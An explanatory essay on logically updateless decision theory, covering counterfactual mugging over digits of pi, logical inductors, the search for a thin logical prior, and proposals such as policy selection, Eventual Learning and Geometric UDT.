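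## Can an agent learn mathematical facts without changing what it cares about?

An agent that calculates the digit of pi and updates on the result will refuse to pay Omega, although it wanted to pay beforehand. For facts the agent observes, such as the result of a coin toss, the updateless approach removes this conflict and still lets the agent learn. Nobody has found an equally good method for facts the agent computes. A logical inductor incorporates such facts as it runs, and its later prices don't show what it would have believed if a computation had come out differently.

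### Learning from observations

In symbols, an updateless agent with fixed beliefs *p* follows the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; E_p(U \mid \text{my policy is } \pi)$$

An agent that sees the coin land tails may act on that knowledge, but it still gives heads a weight of one half when it compares policies.

Such an agent still takes evidence into account. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a mugging in which Omega asks for $10 on heads, and on tails gives $100 to an agent that would have paid on heads. The coin's bias is unknown, with every value equally likely, and Omega tosses it several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. If twenty demonstration tosses all land heads, the chance of heads on the next toss is 21/22.

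Omega might ask only what the agent would have done after this same run of heads. Paying is then worth (1/22) × 100 − (21/22) × 10 = −5 dollars, so the agent refuses. In general, it pays only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. Omega might instead consider every run the agent could have seen, and give the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall probability of paying. If a run has probability *w*, a policy of paying after it adds ½ × 100*w* = 50*w* to the expected reward and costs at most 10*w*. The agent should therefore pay whatever it sees, so the demonstration affects its choice only if Omega takes it into account.

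Demski and colleagues also prove that an updateless agent has no reason to rewrite itself, provided that its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Any policy in which the agent rewrites itself then produces the same behaviour as some policy in which it doesn't, so it can't achieve higher utility. They find this theorem unsatisfying because a realistic agent can't choose its response to every possible observation in one calculation. It has to think again when a situation arises, and in doing so learns new mathematical facts.

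### Why computations are different

To be updateless about a coin, an agent needs a list of the possible results, a probability for each, and some idea of what it would have believed after seeing each one. It has all three, because it can return to its original beliefs and condition on heads instead of tails.

A logical inductor is harder to query in this way. In Garrabrant and colleagues' design, the traders also do their own calculations and bet on the results. In an example from Benson-Tilsen, the traders have worked out the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi by about stage 10¹⁰⁰, and the price of "this digit is 0" has moved from about 50 cents to nearly $0 or nearly $1. But the inductor never received the digit as a separate piece of evidence, so there is no such piece to remove.

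Suppose a computation has finished and returned 0. The later prices are not a reasonable guide to what the inductor would have believed if the computation had returned 1, because the price of "it returned 1" is now close to zero and prices conditional on it are ratios of tiny numbers. We can go back to the prices at an earlier stage, but this discards everything else the traders have learned since then, and an inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything.

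*Universal Inductors*, a post that followed the 2016 paper on logical induction, proposed a version of the logical inductor that receives no theorems, to help build a logically updateless agent. Conditioning this inductor's prices on the axioms gives its probabilities for statements about arithmetic. The axioms are then explicit evidence, much like the result of a coin toss, and the agent can return to the beliefs it had without them.

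This does not solve the problem, because the traders still calculate. Even if we condition on enough axioms to define the digit of pi, the price is about 50 cents at an early stage and nearly zero or $1 at a very late stage. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* concludes that the approach confused being updateless about which mathematical theory describes the agent's world with being updateless about the results of computations. An agent can do the first and still update on every computation it runs within that theory.

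### A bit that only the agent knows

In the second half of *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant shows how this harms an agent. Each day the agent takes 5 or 10, as in the five-and-ten problem. When it acts, it knows a bit *b*, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A predictor with far more computing power doesn't know *b*, but it can work out what the agent would do for either value.

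If *b* = 1, the agent gets a bonus for being predicted to take the 5 when *b* = 0. With a bonus of 10, its utility is

$$U = A + 10\, b \cdot Q(A = 5 \mid b = 0)$$

where *A* is the amount the agent takes and *Q* is the predictor's probability. There are four policies.

| Policy | Utility if *b* = 0 | Utility if *b* = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always take the 5 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
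| Take the 5 if *b* = 0 and the 10 if *b* = 1 | 5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Take the 10 if *b* = 0 and the 5 if *b* = 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

The best policy varies with the bit and averages 12.5. It does better than taking the 10 every time if the bonus is more than 5. But an agent that uses a logical inductor and explores learns to take the 10 almost always. When *b* = 0, there is no bonus, so the 10 is worth 5 more than the 5. When *b* = 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done with the other bit. Its present action doesn't affect that, so the 10 is again worth 5 more, and more experience only confirms both comparisons.

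In the earlier problem where the agent's own inductor was the predictor, exploration misled the agent because the predictor couldn't foresee it. Here the predictor is much stronger and has accurate counterfactuals, but the agent still fails. Before learning the bit, the agent would have wanted to commit to taking the 5 when *b* = 0, so it isn't reflectively stable.

Garrabrant thinks the problem looks contrived but is common in real life. Someone who sometimes has secrets may refuse to answer certain questions even when they have nothing to hide. Refusing is slightly awkward on most days, but when they do have a secret, others can't infer it from their silence. If they decided each day based only on that day's facts, they would answer whenever they had no secret, and their first refusal would give them away. Garrabrant adds that this kind of problem is central to poker.

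In the formal version, the bits are sentences that Peano arithmetic neither proves nor disproves, and the agent's inductor receives their values from outside, so they are more like observations than results of computations. An agent with ordinary Bayesian beliefs could return to its prior, give each value of the bit probability one half, and choose the best policy. The agent in the example can't, because a logical inductor doesn't have a prior of this kind. A designer who knew that this bit mattered could program the agent to consider both values, but an inductor takes in many facts without marking which to set aside.

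*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* suggests that a good theory of logical counterfactuals would also help with this obstacle. An agent that trusted such a theory could use it to work out what utility it would have received by following another strategy. Being updateless about logic would then depend on the theory of counterfactuals, whereas Benson-Tilsen hoped to get the counterfactuals from a suitable set of updateless beliefs.

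### The thin logical prior

Those beliefs are the thin logical prior that Benson-Tilsen asked for. The prior should be computable, and it should meet four conditions:

- **It is updateless.** Computing it more precisely doesn't make it take in any more logical facts. A prior takes in a fact when it starts to give less weight to worlds where the fact is false.
- **It knows the consequences of policies.** The agent uses the prior to work out what each policy would lead to.
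- **It can learn from computations.** An agent in a complicated world needs the results of long calculations, so the prior must have a way of using them.
- **It is thin, not small.** It remains the standard by which the agent judges its policies, and doesn't just start the agent off.

Facts cause instability only when the agent newly learns them, not when they are in its prior from the start. Omega can't profitably mug an agent over a digit that the agent has always known, and the agent never had a different preference to regret. Benson-Tilsen would also accept a prior that included a few facts, if the resulting agent were still stable.

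The first two conditions are in tension. An agent usually has to calculate to know what a policy leads to, but the prior mustn't include the results of calculations. Benson-Tilsen asks, "how can you meta-think without doing any actual thinking?" In a similar problem in classical probability theory, where we want beliefs that reflect certain information and nothing else, we choose the distribution with maximum entropy, which is the most spread-out one compatible with that information. Nobody knows the equivalent for logical information.

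It is also unclear what kind of mathematical object the prior should be. One candidate is a single probability distribution over infinite sequences of zeros and ones. Each sequence represents a world and gives every sentence a truth value, and we could require these values to respect "and", "or" and "not". The agent learns the result of a computation by conditioning this distribution on that result.

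The other candidate is a map that assigns a distribution P[*o*] to each finite list *o* of computations and their supposed results. Here P[*o*](φ) is the agent's best guess about whether φ would be true if those computations had those results. The list may include results that the computations don't actually have, so the map is explicitly a system of logical counterfactuals.

The two candidates amount to the same thing if adding a supposition ψ to the list always works like ordinary conditioning:

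$$P[o \cup \{\psi\}](\varphi) = \frac{P[o](\varphi \wedge \psi)}{P[o](\psi)}$$

The map is otherwise more general. In Newcomb's problem, let ψ be "my program takes only box B" and φ be "box B is full". If the predictor is right 99% of the time, conditioning on ψ gives φ probability 0.99. A causal agent treats the contents as fixed, so it gives φ the same probability with or without ψ. A map can represent these suppositions, but they violate the condition.

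Demski's Dutch book argument supports the condition, at least for suppositions about actions the agent might take. The troll bridge problem supports a map that can break the condition, because such a map could let an agent cross safely. The choice between the two types therefore depends partly on an unresolved question about counterfactuals.

A comment on Benson-Tilsen's post suggests studying hidden updating as a problem about beliefs, separately from decisions. Some of the inductor's traders may be programs with their own goals, which predict badly to influence whoever relies on the prices. An agent might then have good reason not to trust its inductor, even after the inductor has run long enough to learn everything the agent knows.

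### Why not a small prior?

A small prior is a finite set of beliefs that an agent computes once. The agent uses these beliefs to choose which computations to run next, then uses the results to choose what to run after that. Benson-Tilsen attributes an idea of this kind to Paul Christiano.

Such an agent is probably reflectively stable, but only in a trivial sense. If it will later face a counterfactual mugging over a digit of pi, it can use its original beliefs to choose a successor program that pays. The successor may decide in an entirely different way, so calling the agent stable means only that it does whatever seemed best at one early moment. With a thin prior, we could still explain a much later decision by the beliefs the agent used to make it.

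The difference isn't absolute, since Benson-Tilsen would accept a small prior if it contained enough information for the agent to learn from later computations and the designers understood it well enough to predict what the agent would do. A finite set of beliefs isn't hard to write down, but its consequences are hard to predict.

### Attempts to build one

*Naturalistic Logical Updates* constructs a computable prior that meets some of these conditions. The prior is based on a process that draws sentences at random and keeps each one if it is consistent, under a decidable logic of provability, with those already kept. A sentence's prior probability is the chance that it ends up among those kept. The process doesn't search without limit for theorems of arithmetic, so false claims about distant digits of pi can have some probability.

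The agent learns by conditioning on the claim that a proof exists. For example, the probabilities of the ten sentences "the digit is 0" through "the digit is 9" add up to 1 given that there is a valid proof that exactly one of them is true. Given that there is a proof that the digit is 8, "the digit is 8" gets probability 1. The prior stays fixed. It makes no difference whether the agent found the proof itself or learned of it from another computer.

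This is close to what an updateless agent needs, but the post doesn't show that the beliefs converge to a consistent set as proofs accumulate. The construction also doesn't lower a sentence's probability after a long, unsuccessful search for its proof, and an agent that can prove very little would need it to.

A more recent approach keeps the logical inductor and treats its price changes as observations. Sam Eisenstat devised it in unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe. The agent observes the inductor's full list of prices each day, and its policy is a function from such lists to actions. But a sentence stating the whole list is far too long for the inductor to have priced, so the agent has no probability for the observation.

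Eisenstat adds prices for these long sentences. If *R* is a possible list of tomorrow's prices and *R*[φ] is the price it gives to φ, today's price must satisfy

$$P_{n-1}(\varphi) = \sum_R P_{n-1}(\text{tomorrow's list is } R)\; R[\varphi]$$

For example, suppose tomorrow's price of "the digit is even" is equally likely to be 90 cents or 10 cents. Today's price must then be 50 cents. When the agent sees tomorrow's list of prices, it adopts them by an ordinary Bayesian update. An updateless agent could therefore consider what it would have done with a different list.

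However, an inductor can also satisfy these equations by assigning probability one to its prices staying the same, so that any actual change has probability zero. Demski and colleagues conclude that the long sentences need further rules of coherence, and that the agent also needs sensible beliefs about what its policy would lead to. They conjecture that suitable rules would make updateless decisions possible, but have not proved it.

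*UDT1.01*, a series of posts on LessWrong, proposes an inductor that can answer questions addressed to an earlier stage. The earlier stage doesn't need beliefs about everything in advance, because it can think about a question when it arrives, for a time proportional to the question's length. If the question is about the trillionth digit of pi, that is far too little time to calculate the answer, so the earlier stage remains uncertain and pays Omega. But it can immediately tell that 206,892,346 is even, so it refuses to pay when asked about that.

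An ordinary inductor can't do this because each price may depend on many others, so it has to solve for all of them together. The new design assigns sentences to the floors of an infinite hotel by length. A trader betting on a sentence may look only at prices from the same day or earlier, and only for sentences of the same length or shorter. The trader carries any money it hasn't spent or left behind up to the next floor. The inductor can then compute the price of any one sentence in a finite number of steps.

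Under this restriction, a trader can no longer use the price of a longer sentence to correct the price of a shorter one. This blocks some betting arguments for coherence, including one that the agent's expected utility today should match what it expects its later estimates to be. Early beliefs about extremely long sentences also remain unreliable, because a trader that sets aside money for them can't use that money in the meantime.

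The rule about thinking time also depends on how Omega phrases the question. If Omega stated the position of a digit as a long row of ones, the agent would have enough time to calculate the digit and refuse. The author considers this reasonable, but an agent whose choice to pay depends on the notation doesn't seem to be acting on a stable view of how much the odd and even cases matter.

### Choosing policies early

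The other proposals accept that the agent will be updateless about some computations and not others. The simplest lets an early stage of the inductor choose the policy. Leaving out exploration and some details, the method in *Policy selection solves most problems* is

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_\pi\; E_{f(n)}(U \mid \text{policy} = \pi), \qquad A_n = \pi_n(P_n)$$

Here *f*(*n*) is the early stage and *P*ₙ stands for the latest prices. The function *f* might be the logarithm of *n*.

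The agent pays Omega as long as the digit is too hard to compute by stage *f*(*n*). If *f* is the logarithm to base 2 and the inductor needs 20 stages to compute the digit, *f*(*n*) doesn't reach that stage until day 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. But if the inductor also needs 20 stages to form sensible beliefs about Omega, the agent chooses its policies without those beliefs until the same day.

The right stage also depends on the problem. Suppose someone builds an agent to plant flowers, and runs it only after checking that it will. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Planting is the better policy only when judged from a stage at which the agent doesn't yet know that it exists. If its first sensory data arrive before that stage, it already knows that it exists and has no reason to plant anything.

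Two commenters proposed ways to avoid choosing *f*. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the beginning and decide immediately. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs aren't good enough to recognise one. Richard Ngo suggested using an even earlier stage, *f*(*f*(*n*)), to decide how the early stage should choose.

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on logically updateless decisions, replied to Ngo that extra levels can help in particular cases but don't remove the trade-off. They protect more against learning too much, but they also give more control to a stage that knows very little. Soto considers the general problem unsolvable, because having too little information is what makes an early stage chaotic. Someone could pick out the useful facts in advance only if they had already thought about them or had been lucky with the prior. This seems right,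 although it leaves open whether one choice of *f* works well enough in the situations an agent is likely to meet.

An agent that chooses its policy early is also committed to it. The policy may be able to examine other policies and copy a better one, but the method doesn't ensure this. Demski also finds no single correct set of counterfactuals here, because each stage of the inductor makes different predictions about what would follow from each policy, and there is no special reason to treat any one stage's predictions as the right ones.

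### Updating on computations only

A reader of Soto's *Updatelessness Doesn't Solve Most Problems* proposed a simpler division, in which the agent updates on everything it computes but nothing it observes. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it can still cooperate in problems like counterfactual mugging with a coin.

Such an agent gives up the gains from muggings over digits of pi. In the hidden-bit problem, it averages 12.5 if it observes the bit but only 10 if it computes the bit. The reader accepted this because such problems are probably rare. An agent that expected one could also bind itself in advance, for example by building a different agent to face Omega, but relying on this means admitting that the original agent isn't reflectively stable.

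Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between computations and observations. Suppose one agent calculates the 10,000th digit of pi and another reads it in a printed table. Under this proposal, the agent that calculated the digit refuses to pay Omega, while the agent that read it may pay, although both know the same fact. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* aims instead for the source of a mathematical result not to matter.

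Soto was more worried about other agents. Some of them may benefit from staying updateless about logic, for instance by committing early in a negotiation, before they have thought much about it. An agent that always updates on its computations will work out that they have done this and may then have to give in. It could make its own commitments, but only before it has done the thinking that would show which ones are wise.

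In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the suggestion that updateless agents are afraid of information. He said such an agent can learn anything, because it reacts to each fact as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the past self still has to decide which actions should depend on which facts, and that no rule settles this for every set of beliefs. Two updateless agents with different priors may therefore fail to cooperate even if both follow their theory perfectly.

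### Facing facts eventually

An updateless agent can go wrong if its prior contains strange possibilities. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a prior that gives a 50% chance to living among lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse muggings. If the lizards' reward is larger than the gain from paying Omega, the agent refuses to pay on Earth too, however long it lives there without seeing a lizard. Agents need broad priors to learn about unfamiliar worlds, and broad priors contain many such possibilities. A prior that includes false mathematics would presumably contain even more.

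Demski's proposed rule, Eventual Learning, updates the agent's prior slowly. At time *t*, the agent chooses policies using the beliefs it would have had at some earlier time *s*(*t*), and *s*(*t*) grows without limit. The rule is a version of open-minded updatelessness, which LessWrong's page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

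Suppose the agent uses the beliefs it had at half its present age. If Omega tosses a coin in week 10 and asks for $100 every week because of that toss, the agent pays until about week 20 and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent's older beliefs never include the latest toss, so it always pays. Choosing policies early has the same effect for digits of pi, because *f*(*n*) also grows without limit. The early stage eventually computes any particular digit, but there are always harder digits it has not yet computed.

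An imaginary critic in Demski's post objects that an updateless agent departs from what is best in its own world only for a good reason, and that an agent that must eventually ignore this reason has an incentive to rewrite itself so that it doesn't. Demski replies that a reason in the prior is good only if the prior is good, and that nobody had proved that updateless agents avoid rewriting themselves. The 2025 theorem answers the second point for idealised agents. It doesn't help an agent with a foolish prior, because it assumes the agent judges every policy by that prior.

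### Bargaining between possibilities

Demski made a more definite proposal in *Geometric UDT* (2025), starting from an agent that has to learn what its designers value. The designers know that people value either puppies or rainbows, with equal odds, and the agent can find out which within three seconds. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Finding out and acting accordingly is therefore worth 95 on average.

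But whichever values people have, they may care as much about what happens in the other possible world as about what happens in their own. Always making rainbows is then worth ½ × (100 + 100) = 100, while acting on what people turn out to value is still worth only 95, so an updateless machine makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies. Demski thinks such values are hard to rule out. Mathematics contains a description of the other world, and someone who cares about abstract patterns may care about what happens in it.

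Demski's solution treats the possibilities *H*ᵢ as parties to a negotiation. Each is guaranteed what it would get from a fallback policy π₀, in which the agent updates in the ordinary way. The agent then chooses the policy with the largest product of gains over that fallback:

$$\arg\max_\pi \prod_i \Big( E(U \mid H_i, \pi) - E(U \mid H_i, \pi_0) \Big)$$

In the example, neither party can gain unless the other loses, so the agent keeps to the fallback and makes whatever people turn out to want. A commenter thought the agent should always make rainbows, because under both sets of values it doesn't matter which world the rainbows are in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed that this would be right if people's preferences were an even mixture. But if the odds represent uncertainty about what people truly value, always making rainbows risks a disaster that the agent could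 have avoided. The method has trouble when two possible sets of values are exact opposites, because whatever one gains the other loses, so the product can't favor a change that would benefit everybody else.

Demski believes the same method applies to uncertainty about the correct prior. For a digit of pi, the outcome depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even" are separate parties, the even party would pay $100 and get nothing in return, so it won't agree. If they form a single party, the agent pays, as an ordinary updateless agent would.

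Demski's 2026 post *Coherent Care* interprets this division as a record of what the agent is unsure it cares about. At one extreme, every fact bears on the agent's values and it updates on all of them, while at the other it is certain of its values and fully updateless. An agent may refuse to pay Omega because it wants money in the real world, whichever world that turns out to be. For that agent, learning the digit also means learning what it cares about. Demski admits that the details are not worked out, and the approach still requires a prior. According to the post, one of the main questions for supporters of updateless decision theory is which mathematical truths that prior should contain.

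*Understanding Trust Project Update*, from January 2026, reports extending the 2025 theorems to agents whose every action has some chance of disrupting their own computation. *Abram Demski*, a profile on the website of the research mentoring programme MATS, describes a move away from perfecting decision theory. Demski now studies agents that update in the ordinary way, and when one logical inductor should trust another.
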